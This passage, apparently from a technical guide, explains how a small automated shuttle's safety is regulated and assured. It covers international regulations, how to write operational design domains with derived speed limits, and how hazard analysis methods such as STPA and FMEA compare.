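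This works badly for a learned component because developers do not hard-code its behaviour from requirements, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A neural network's code consists largely of the same few arithmetic operations repeated millions of times, so a single photograph may exercise nearly every line. Engineers would then have almost complete code coverage but know very little about whether the network can recognise a runway.

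The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aeronautical systems, designated ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether the existing standards fitted machine learning and set out what a new one would need. The draft standard went out for public comment in August 2025, with publication due at the end of that year. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

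The first issue will cover only systems trained on labelled examples that stop learning before they enter service, and only up to assurance level C, according to a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) on the seventh draft. Aviation reserves levels A and B for functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft or kill or seriously injure people on board, so a manufacturer could not use this issue to certify a neural network that lands an airliner on its own. The working group's separate analysis of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

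### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two texts on automated driving systems with largely the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that two texts were needed because there are two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and an approval from one counts in the others. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can choose to write into their own law.

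Both texts cover automated driving systems, including "Level 3" systems, which can hand control back to a driver. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to retirement. Sidley notes that the January draft required periodic independent audits of the safety management system, both internal and external.

The manufacturer must also test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible, for example by comparing predicted stopping distances with measured ones. The results go into a safety case. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

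The rules set no numerical pass mark for any of this. Sidley quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", which includes no rate, distance or test speed. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Under proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer would explain how it applies that benchmark, and authorities would not presume that any one approach is better. One company might use crash statistics while another models how quickly a good driver reacts. Both approaches could be reasonable, but their results would be hard to compare.

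Regulation No. 185 is due to enter into force around 30 January 2027, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it in December 2026. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, calls the text a "draft Regulation" and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), in The Straits Times, also gave January 2027, but UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the June vote. The global technical regulation has no comparable date for manufacturers, because it binds them only through national law.

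The texts are also unfinished. Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no matching assessment instructions, and assessment instructions with no matching requirement, according to a British paper from September 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed a review of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. The drafters plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

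### The European Union

EU Regulation 2022/1426 already sets binding rules for driverless vehicles. It requires tests and an assessment of the manufacturer's documents, which must show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The European Commission explains that driving systems are too complex to assess by tests alone. The documents include the operating limits, the acceptance criteria and the plan for handling failures.

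An EU approval covers only the vehicle. Member states can still regulate how driverless vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport, so even with a valid approval, the shuttle could need permission from a national or local authority before it carries anyone.

The EU also limits manufacturers to registering 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year under its scheme for small series. In March 2026, the Commission took the first step towards lifting this cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a designated area. The amendment added technical rules for that use, including a top speed of 30 km/h and a list of test scenarios. Testers place a small object in the car's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or just over the top of a downward ramp, and the car must stop before reaching it.

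### Britain

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but much of the detail is still missing. The Act requires ministers to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which so far exists only in draft. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer overall. They will guide decisions about whether to authorise a vehicle and whether it remains safe enough in use.

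The Scottish Law Commission, which helped develop the policy behind the Act, had weighed this benchmark against "safer than the average human driver". The average includes people who drive drunk or while texting, so a vehicle could be safer than average and still be worse than a careful driver. But analysts can estimate the average from crash records, whereas no database lists only careful drivers.

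In *UN automated driving regulation*, a commentary from the law firm Shoosmiths, Gardner (2026) expects Britain to use the UN rules for much of the technical approval. The Act adds domestic steps, including authorisation, operator licences and supervision of vehicles in use. It also has a separate permit scheme for automated passenger services, which the shuttle's operator would need to look at.

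### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. No federal authority approves a car before sale, although the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a defect and order a recall. By law, the standards must be specific and objective. That makes it difficult to turn a safety case into a federal standard, because whether an argument is convincing is partly a matter of judgement. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

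Much of the federal work has gone into standards that assume a human driver. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* examines how 81 of them apply to unusual vehicle designs, particularly automated ones. In September 2025 the agency announced plans to amend several, including those on wipers and defrosting, which protect the driver's view, because an automated vehicle may have no driver. A shuttle with no steering wheel or mirrors may need an exemption until such changes are complete.

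In January, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for comments on the UN template, including whether it conflicts with American standards. The US is expected to consider adopting the template, but it can decline and give its reasons. Sidley thinks the US almost certainly won't copy the text into federal regulations. Since July, NHTSA has also been collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and safety management. Companies already have to report certain crashes to the agency. States set their own rules on who may run driverless vehicles, and a bill introduced in Congress in February would replace many of them with a federal framework.

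China planned to build on the UN template with more specific technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, followed on 30 July and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Fixed tests or a safety case?

These laws differ most in how far they rely on tests that the regulator sets in advance. If two shuttles approach the same dummy at the same speed in such a test and only one stops, anyone can see which did better. The regulator can refuse the one that didn't stop without a long dispute about the quality of an argument, and a small manufacturer knows what it has to achieve.

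But no list of tests can cover everything a shuttle will encounter. Suppose its engineers identify ten conditions that affect the detector, such as rain, the angle of the sun and the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and choose four values for each. That gives 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. At ten minutes per test, running them all would take about 20 years of continuous testing. A regulator has to select a tiny fraction of them, and once the list is public, manufacturers can tune their vehicles to it.

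A safety case can cover more hazards, because the manufacturer has to look for ones the regulator never thought of. It also works for new technology. A rule that set a minimum camera range would be useless for a shuttle that relied on lasers, but a company with either design can try to show that its vehicle stops in time.

The weak point is the reviewers, because under Regulation No. 185 one country's approval counts in others, and a manufacturer might look for the least demanding authority. The regulation includes provisions on the competence of authorities. When Switzerland asked whether these would also apply to authorities that receive another country's approval, Britain replied that they would apply only to those that grant one, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs. Swiss passengers may therefore depend on the competence of a foreign authority.

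Fixed tests involve judgement too. In the EU's parking tests, the approval authority sets the pass marks, so they may differ between countries. The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Read literally, this definition would allow a car that cannot detect a crawling toddler to be tested with a taller dummy. A sensible authority would refuse, but that decision would take the same kind of judgement that a safety case requires.

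The best arrangement is probably a safety case that includes compulsory tests. Every shuttle should have to stop for a child-sized dummy in rain, however good its documentation. The regulator should also choose some tests that the manufacturer hasn't seen. The EU comes closest to this, since its authorities can demand extra scenarios for parking systems. The UN rules also allow it, because authorities can require demonstrations or more testing, but how often they do so will depend on their budgets and expertise.

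### The shuttle's list

Suppose the shuttle will run in an EU town. It falls under the "hub-to-hub" category of Regulation 2022/1426, and a fleet of five is well below the cap of 1,500. The manufacturer applies for approval of the vehicle, and the operator asks the relevant authority for permission to run the service. The EU will probably incorporate Regulation No. 185 into its own rules, so the engineers should organise their evidence to suit both regulations. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), a survey of automated driving, lists UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates, which the engineers should also check.

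None of the standards in the table replaces these approvals, but several help produce the evidence. The engineers can use ISO 26262 for a brake controller that stops working, ISO 21448 for a detector that misses a branch in heavy rain, and ISO/PAS 8800 for the data that trained the detector. ISO/TS 5083 helps them check the whole system, and UL 4600 helps them look for gaps in the safety case. They don't need to follow the aviation standards, but they can borrow ideas from them.

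Dividing the safety case between the two companies would also help. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed this for low-speed automated vehicles in Britain, with the manufacturer providing a system safety case and the operator providing a deployment safety case. The manufacturer would show that the shuttle can stop within 20 m from 8 m/s on a wet road, and the operator would show that someone clears the leaves from the steepest stretch and takes the shuttle out of service when it floods.

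If a third company supplies the driving software, the manufacturer needs access to that company's evidence, and the contract should guarantee it. British officials have suggested that authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, so they would not have to repeat the same audit for every model. They also warned that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Until the rules are settled, the shuttle's manufacturer should assume that it will be responsible for the whole vehicle, including the supplier's software.

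## Writing down the operating limits

The approval documents for the shuttle have to state its operating limits precisely enough for engineers to design tests and for the operator to decide whether to run it on a wet morning. A phrase like "normal weather on suitable roads" is too vague for either purpose. The engineers instead list the conditions that matter, choose a measurable attribute for each, and set thresholds. They also record which combinations of conditions are forbidden and what the shuttle does at each boundary.

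### Listing the conditions

It helps to start from a published classification, because an engineer listing operating conditions from scratch will probably miss some, such as tram tracks. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), the usual classification for road vehicles, sorts operating conditions into three groups. *Scenery* is everything fixed in place, such as lanes, junctions, kerbs and the road surface. It includes traffic lights because they stay in place even though their signals change. *Environmental conditions* include weather, airborne particles, lighting and radio connectivity. *Dynamic elements* are the things that move, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself.

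The classification grew out of a British document, PAS 1883, from 2020. The British Standards Institution has since rewritten that document as *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), a free guide to the ISO standard. The guide has more examples and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as cyclists.

The 2020 version needed those additions. In a report for Britain's Department for Transport, HORIBA MIRA found that it covered the weather thoroughly but moving objects in far less detail. The consultancy also objected to grouping connectivity with the weather, because a company can design and control a data link but has little control over the weather.

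China's standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 45312-2025* (2025), is wider. It covers *operational design conditions*, which include the state of the vehicle and the people in it as well as the surroundings. OpenODC's *Open Platform for Automated Driving Operational Design Conditions*, an open-source transcription of the standard, lists 144 elements in seven categories. The manufacturer marks many of them "allowed" or "not allowed", but for others it has to give a degree, such as the size of pothole the vehicle can handle.

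*The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System* explains that the scope is wider because an ODD describes only the outside world, while the vehicle's internal state also affects whether it can drive safely. A shuttle with a dirty lens, on its own route on a clear day, is within its ODD but unfit to drive. ISO leaves the vehicle's internal state to an optional annex. HORIBA MIRA would keep it out of the ODD and cover it in a *minimum equipment list*, an idea borrowed from aviation. The list states which parts must be working in each mode, so a failed sensor might mean a lower top speed instead of a cancelled service.

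At least one of the documents should include this information, though it matters little which. Worn tyres can lengthen the shuttle's 20 m stopping distance, just as rain can.

### The route on paper and the real one

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions engineers designed a vehicle for. The *target operational domain* is the set of conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and the *current operational domain* is the set of conditions around it now. Suppose a shuttle's ODD requires lanes at least 3 m wide, but delivery vans narrow one bend to 2.6 m every Friday. The vans are part of the target domain from the start and become part of the current domain when the shuttle reaches them.

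The standard is confusing about how these relate. ISO writes that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, but a few lines later that one can generally expect the reverse. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain (2024)* attributes this kind of confusion to a lack of basic terms, which led people to invent too many new ones. In practice, the engineers need to find every part of the target domain that lies outside the ODD and deal with it. For the Friday vans, they could redesign the shuttle's steering, ask the council to ban parking on the bend, or have the shuttle wait.

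HORIBA MIRA recommends that the target domain name the actual route, even if the ODD is generic. A school or an eye hospital beside the road affects who is likely to step into it, and a list of road types would not show this. Under the recommendation, a company could not test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then run it in Milton Keynes. Some people HORIBA MIRA consulted disagreed because they wanted one approval valid anywhere. HORIBA MIRA kept the requirement but would accept less testing on a new route if the manufacturer had good evidence from similar ones.

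That is a fair compromise, and it takes the shuttle's makers very little work. The route is only 6 km long, so they can walk it, write down what they find, and build the ODD from that.

### Choosing things that someone can measure

A limit such as "no glare" is hard to apply. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, gives bright, oblique sunlight as an example of a condition in which a vehicle's cameras may work poorly. Engineers could restate the limit in terms of angles, so that the sun must not be both less than 10° above the horizon and within 30° of the direction of travel. A computer can check this a day ahead from the time, position and heading.

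The State Administration for Market Regulation makes this a general rule by requiring that the driving system be able to identify every listed condition continuously. The rule guards well against vague wording, but it is difficult to meet for some of the standard's own elements, which include leaves and oil stains on the road. The NDS Association, which develops digital map standards, describes a more flexible arrangement in which a central server also evaluates conditions, using data from infrastructure and other vehicles. A daily inspection by the operator is probably enough for leaves, but the shuttle has to detect fog by itself because fog can arrive between two stops.

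Sometimes the obvious attribute stands in for another. Rain matters to the shuttle partly because it shortens the distance at which the detector works. A rain gauge at the depot may be dry while it pours at the other end of the route. The shuttle could instead record how far away it detects signposts whose positions are on its map, which is closer to what the engineers need to know. They should still set a limit on rainfall, because rain also affects the brakes.

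### Deriving the speed limit

Detection range leads directly to a speed limit. *GB/T 44721-2024 (2024)*, another Chinese standard, requires the detection range to suit the operating conditions, and for the shuttle this is a matter of arithmetic. If it travels at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at rate a, it needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. With a delay of 0.5 s, braking at 2 m/s² and 30 m of detection, the highest speed at which it can stop in time satisfies

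0.5v + v²/4 = 30

Multiplying by 4 gives v² + 2v − 120 = 0, and the positive solution is v = 10 m/s, or 36 km/h.

At that speed the shuttle would stop with its bumper touching the branch. The engineers therefore divide the 30 m by 1.5 and plan to stop within 20 m. The equation becomes v² + 2v − 80 = 0, which gives 8 m/s, or 28.8 km/h. Cutting the distance by a third lowers the speed by only a fifth, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

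The figure of 1.5 is only a judgement, unlike a building code's partial factors, but its effect is easy to calculate. At 8 m/s the shuttle can still stop within 30 m if the brakes slow it at only about 1.2 m/s², but not if it also detects the obstacle late.

The same calculation gives a limit of 6 m/s for a detection range of 18 m and 4 m/s for 9 m.

Hills and oncoming traffic need separate treatment. On an 8% downhill slope, gravity cancels about 0.8 m/s² of the braking, so the shuttle needs just over 30 m to stop from 8 m/s, which uses up the whole margin. A limit of 6 m/s is better for the slope because the shuttle can stop from that speed in about 18 m.

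Suppose part of the route is a single lane, where a cyclist may ride straight towards the shuttle at 5 m/s. From 8 m/s, the shuttle takes 4.5 seconds to stop. In that time it covers 20 m and the cyclist covers 22.5 m, for a total of 42.5 m, which is far more than 30 m. From 4 m/s, the shuttle stops in 2.5 seconds, and the two cover a total of 18.5 m. The limit for the single lane should therefore be 4 m/s.

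### Combinations and boundaries

These limits depend on one another. If the ODD set only a maximum speed of 8 m/s and a minimum detection range of 9 m, it would permit both at once, and the shuttle would hit obstacles. In a similar example from guidance quoted by HORIBA MIRA, a trial vehicle may drive at 70 mph on a dry day but only 40 mph in rain.

Shakeri (2024), in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach*, illustrates the underlying mathematics with a small example. Three road types (motorway, regional and rural) and two times of day make six possible combinations, and an operational domain is a set of such combinations. If a vehicle can do everything except drive on rural roads at night, its ODD contains five of the six. Separate lists of permitted roads and permitted times cannot express this ODD, because rural roads and night would both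 have to be listed, which would also permit driving on rural roads at night.

A short ODD for the shuttle could look like this, with hypothetical thresholds:

| Condition | Limit | How to check it | At the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The mapped 6 km route | Satellite position and map | Stop and call the operator |
| Speed | 8 m/s with 30 m of detection, 6 m/s with 18 m, 4 m/s with 9 m | Wheel sensors; range at which it detects known signposts | Slow down; below 9 m, stop at the roadside |
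| Downhill stretch (up to 8%) | 6 m/s, and only with 30 m of detection | Map | Wait at the stop above the hill |
| Single-lane stretch | 4 m/s, and only with 30 m of detection | Map | Wait at the stop before it |
| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm per hour | Gauges at both ends of the route | Drive to the next stop and wait |
| Air temperature | Above 3 °C, to avoid ice | Thermometer | Drive to the next stop and wait |
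| Low sun | Not below 10° and within 30° of the direction of travel | Clock, position and heading | Wait at the previous stop |
| Road surface | No standing water or drifts of leaves | Operator's inspection before the first trip | Do not start |
| Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, vans and buses | Obstacle detector | Stop for anything else |
| Vehicle and passengers | Brakes and sensors pass their self-test; doors shut; passengers seated | Self-test, door and seat sensors | Do not leave the stop |

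The last column needs as much thought as the thresholds. *GB/T 44721-2024* requires a reasonable response both when conditions are about to fall outside the limits and when they already have. For example, the shuttle could stop taking new passengers when rain reaches 5 mm per hour and still have time to reach a stop. Some limits need no response on the road. HORIBA MIRA quotes Waymo's explanation that passengers can't select a destination outside the approved area. The runtime monitor handles the separate problem of detecting in time that the shuttle is reaching a limit.

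The engineers also have to state how to treat anything missing from the table. In a *restrictive* ODD, anything the document doesn't list is outside the limits. In a *permissive* one, it is inside unless the document excludes it. The table doesn't list snow, so the shuttle could run in snow only under a permissive ODD, and only above 3 °C. A restrictive ODD is much safer, but the shuttle would have to stop whenever it met a horse, because the table doesn't list horses either.

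### Letting a computer check the document

The shuttle's table has ten rows, but a full ODD can have hundreds of entries that several teams edit. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tried writing one in a form that a computer can check. They used Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files, to build templates for the ISO 34503 classification.

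A template sets the type and range of each entry. Lane width, for example, has to be a number between 2.7 and 3.2 m. Some entries have default values, but the direction of travel does not, so users have to choose left or right. Required entries like this catch gaps, and the range checks catch some contradictions. The researchers set a global speed limit of 30 and wrote an ODD with a limit of 15, which the software accepted and turned into a standard data file and a diagram. When they changed the 15 to 31, the software did not produce the file and identified the line that broke the rule.

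The researchers judged that their method fully met five of their own eight criteria and partly met the other three. The software has no built-in version history, so a team needs another tool to record who changed a limit and why. The templates do not refer directly to the ISO classification, so someone has to translate each term carefully. The researchers call the work a proof of concept that may contain errors, and it did not involve a vehicle.

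Such a check can miss the ambiguity in the speed example, where the template stores the limit as a number without a unit, so one engineer could read 30 as km/h and another as mph. Defaults are also risky because an entry nobody considered looks the same in the finished file as one somebody chose. Skoglund and colleagues advise setting safety-critical entries explicitly.

For the shuttle, the most useful rule would be the stopping calculation itself. The engineers could require that 0.5v + v²/4 never exceed the detection range divided by 1.5. If someone lowered the detection range to 25 m for a new detector but left the speed at 8 m/s, the computer would reject the file, though it could not check whether the 25 m was correct.

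Companies also need to exchange these files. ASAM (2025), a standards body for vehicle simulation and testing, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a common format, in April 2025. Engineers can use it to translate an ODD between several formats, including spreadsheets. It also covers target and current domains. A team starting now should probably look at OpenODD before designing its own templates.

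### Deriving the limits from recorded data

Experts can easily specify a maximum rainfall, but specifying how rain, light, speed and traffic interact is harder. There may be years of records that show which combinations occur. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving an operational design domain (ODD) from such records.

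Each record is a point in a space with one dimension per condition. The simplest approach is to draw a *convex hull*, the tightest boundary without dents around all the points, but the hull can include conditions nobody has tested. For example, if the shuttle's records come only from midday and from late evening under street lamps, the hull includes dusk, which lies between them, even though nobody has driven the shuttle into a low sun.

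The researchers instead surround every point with its own small region. They first set some records aside and remove duplicates from the rest. Each remaining point xᵢ then gets a score αᵢ, which is 1 at the point itself and falls with distance. With only one condition, the formula is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)²/(2w²))

where w is a width. The score is about 0.61 at one width from the point and 0.14 at two. Points with close neighbours get wide regions that join up, and isolated points get narrow ones. The scores combine as

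α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

so a condition that scores 0.61 from each of two points has a total of about 0.85.

If some records show conditions known to be unacceptable, the software shrinks the nearby regions until each of those conditions scores below a chosen maximum. The engineers then decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, say 10%, and the software uses the records set aside at the start to set a threshold that matches. Anything that scores below the threshold is outside the ODD.

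Christensen and colleagues first tested this on artificial domains with known shapes. They measured the overlap between the derived and true domains, where 1 is a perfect match. For a domain in two separate parts, their method scored 0.855 and the convex hull scored 0.488. For a banana shape, the scores were 0.775 and 0.338. The hull did slightly better on a ring, with 0.898 against 0.892, but it filled in the hole, which contained the forbidden conditions.

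The method was then applied to data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with about 622,000 points for its vertical part and 386,000 for its horizontal part. More than 99% of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the known domain. But with the 10% setting, it accepted only 59% of the valid conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The records did not cover large parts of the domain, and the 10% applies only to future conditions that resemble the recorded ones.

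In another experiment, the researchers removed one region of the vertical data and treated it as forbidden. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4%, which fell to 0.6% after they supplied examples of the forbidden conditions.

These are good results for a method that errs towards caution. Its main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it finds conditions that are common in the records, and common conditions may not be safe. If drivers took the shuttle through standing water every week and happened to avoid accidents, the method would include standing water in the ODD. The researchers also did not test how the method performs when records are mislabelled or conditions change after data collection.

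The method is therefore better for checking a written ODD than for replacing it. If the shuttle's table allows a condition that rarely appears in the records, the engineers should test more in that condition or narrow the limit. Frequent records of a forbidden condition show that the shuttle has been running outside its written limits.

### Fields instead of roads

Much of this assumes road driving. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) point out that a tractor or harvester drives only in order to do other work. Its ODD has to cover that work as well, and the work changes the surroundings. A harvester turns standing wheat into stubble as it crosses a field, and it raises dust that can shorten its own sensors' range.

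One framework for farm machinery adds a category for the farming process to the usual categories of an operational design domain (ODD). The paper presenting it demonstrates it only on invented examples. An attribute can have a starting value, a trigger and an end value. For example, crop height might be 80 cm until the harvester passes and 15 cm afterwards. Engineers also write scenarios separately from the ODD and compare the two. If a scenario includes a ditch and the ODD does not mention ditches, they revise the ODD and compare again, until no more changes are needed.

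The machines typically work at 20 km/h or less, so they stop quickly, but a towed sprayer can be more than 48 m wide. If a sensor with a 30 m range sits at the middle of a 48 m boom, an obstacle in line with the boom's tip is 24 m to one side, and the sensor first detects it when it is 18 m ahead. With the same brakes, delay and margin as the shuttle, the speed limit is 6 m/s, or 21.6 km/h, just above the typical working speed. With a 54 m boom, it falls to about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. An ODD that left out the boom's width could therefore set a speed limit that is right for the tractor but too high for the boom.

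A shuttle that follows exactly the same line all day may wear ruts into the road, and the Chinese list of conditions includes ruts.

### Limits that are too loose or too tight

Operating limits based on typical values often cause trouble. One group that HORIBA MIRA consulted noted that cyclists may usually ride at 10 or 15 mph, but some reach 30 mph. In the 2.5 seconds that the shuttle needs to stop from 4 m/s, a cyclist at 30 mph covers about 33 m, which is farther than the detector's range. The 4 m/s limit on the single lane therefore protects ordinary cyclists but not fast ones. The engineers would need a longer-range sensor, a passing place or a different route, because driving even more slowly would not solve the problem.

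Rare events are easy to leave out of an ODD because nobody sees them while walking the route in May. The street market comes once a year, and the sun lines up with the main road for two weeks in October. Roadworks can appear overnight, and HORIBA MIRA argues for listing temporary structures separately from permanent ones because the temporary ones keep changing while the vehicle is in service. A restrictive ODD excludes any of these conditions that it doesn't list, but this helps only if the shuttle or its operator can tell that something unlisted is present.

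Tightening every limit in response to such problems would make the shuttle less useful. If it never exceeded 4 m/s, the 6 km trip would take 25 minutes instead of 12.5, and many people could cycle it faster. Several limits together also stop the shuttle more often than any one of them would. If rain, temperature and low sun each stay within their limits for 90% of operating hours, and do so independently, all three are within limits for only 73%. Passengers who find the shuttle stopped about a quarter of the time will go back to their cars. Stops also carry risks, since each one may leave people waiting at a roadside in bad weather.

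*Towards the definition of metrics for the assessment of operational design domains (2023)* proposes metrics for ODDs, such as the percentage of a road network that an ODD covers. For a fixed route, a more useful figure is the share of scheduled trips that the shuttle could have completed last year. The engineers can calculate it from weather records before they build anything. If it is too low, they should improve the detector or the brakes until the evidence supports a wider limit, because changing the number in the table would not make the shuttle stop any sooner.

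## Finding the hazards and specifying the learned components

Once the engineers have written the shuttle's operating limits, they have to work out how it could still hurt someone while staying within them. There are several systematic methods for this, and they differ mainly in where the analyst starts, which affects what the analyst is likely to find.

### Parts, deviations and commands

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst asks how each part could fail and traces the effects up to the whole vehicle. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) did this for a car's collision avoidance system in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. A failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as a measuring device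 scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, although the harm could be just as severe, so a team that looked only at the highest scores would miss it.

A *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, starts from the ways a system could deviate from its intended operation. Chemical engineers developed the method in the 1960s. A team of specialists takes each function of the system and applies guide words to it, such as "more", "less", "early" and "late". When the team applies "more" to the shuttle's speed, it asks what could make the shuttle go too fast and what would happen then.

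*System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from commands, because its inventor, Nancy Leveson, regards accidents as failures of control. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out four steps. Analysts list the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, and work out what could cause each one.

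STPA can identify accidents in which no component fails. The Mars Polar Lander's legs had touchdown sensors that also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The software treated them as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface. In another case, rental cars blocked ferries in Washington state because an anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as cars do on a ferry.

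### The brake command

A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the shuttle's "brake" command at 8 m/s, they could look like this:

| Brake command | Unsafe situation | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A pedestrian is in the shuttle's path | Brake for every pedestrian in the path or about to enter it |
| Given wrongly | The shuttle brakes hard for a plastic bag with a van close behind, or too gently for a pedestrian | Do not brake hard for harmless objects; brake at 2 m/s² or more for people |
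| Given too late | The brakes act more than 1.75 s after a pedestrian comes within 30 m | The brakes act within 0.5 s |
| Stopped too soon | The shuttle releases the brakes because the pedestrian is now too close for the camera to see | Hold the brakes until the path is clear |

The 1.75 s comes from the stopping calculation. Braking from 8 m/s takes 16 m, so the brakes must act while the pedestrian is still at least 16 m away. At 8 m/s, the shuttle covers the 14 m between 30 m and 16 m in 1.75 s. The requirement stays at 0.5 s, leaving a margin of 1.25 s.

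Each entry needs to specify a situation, because the same command can be safe in one and dangerous in another. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to include unsafe commands that a backup is supposed to catch, since the backup may not work.

The analysts then look for causes. Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian on time, but the planning software waits for the laser to confirm the detection, which takes another 1.5 s in heavy rain. Both parts may meet their own specifications, but the total delay is now 2 s, and the shuttle needs 32 m to stop.

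### Which method finds more

*Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) notes that the *STPA Handbook* claims STPA has always found everything the older methods found, and more, but gives no references. The published comparisons favour STPA less strongly than the handbook does.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. The groups analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method each time. One of the three methods was fault tree analysis, in which analysts work backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

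| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement twice when two methods found it. The figures therefore compare how much each method produced and don't measure how many hazards all three missed. The students also had little experience of safety analysis.

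Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the same collision avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, in about the same time. Only 13 hazards were common to both, so together the methods found 30. A different researcher applied each method, so some of the difference in which hazards were found may come from the researchers.

Heikkilä and colleagues studied the case closest to the shuttle, a driverless container carrier that shares its roads with trucks and pedestrians. One team used HAZOP and another used STPA, and they found mostly similar scenarios in similar time. STPA required a much deeper understanding of the method. But a HAZOP team looks for departures from the intended design and assumes that the design is safe, so it can miss cases in which the vehicle behaves as designed and still hurts someone.

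That is a strong reason to use STPA for the shuttle as a whole. The engineers should add FMEA for the brakes, wiring and power supply, where parts wear out and break. Using both takes more time, but in the collision avoidance study either method alone would have missed eight or nine known hazards.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers hazards that exist even when every part works as built. It calls the absence of unreasonable risk from these hazards the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. A *functional insufficiency* is the weakness underlying such a hazard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these insufficiencies into incomplete requirements and technical limits.

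An insufficiency does no harm until a *triggering condition* activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a radar whose field of view is too narrow for bends. This doesn't matter on a straight road, but on a bend the car may not react in time to a slower vehicle ahead.

For the shuttle, the insufficiency might be that its detector needs strong contrast, and the triggering condition might be a pedestrian in a grey coat, at dusk, in rain. The engineers should record all of these details, because the triggering condition for a missed object includes the object itself and anything that made it hard to detect (*STEAM & MoSAFE*, 2023). An annex to ISO 21448 illustrates STPA as one way to find such conditions, according to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*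 (2024), so the brake table is a good place to start.

The standard then sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an adult crosses in daylight, and tests show that the shuttle stops | Area 2: a pedestrian in grey crosses at dusk in rain, and tests show that it may not |
| Unknown | Area 4: a situation nobody has considered, which the shuttle would handle | Area 3: a situation nobody has considered, in which it would hit someone |

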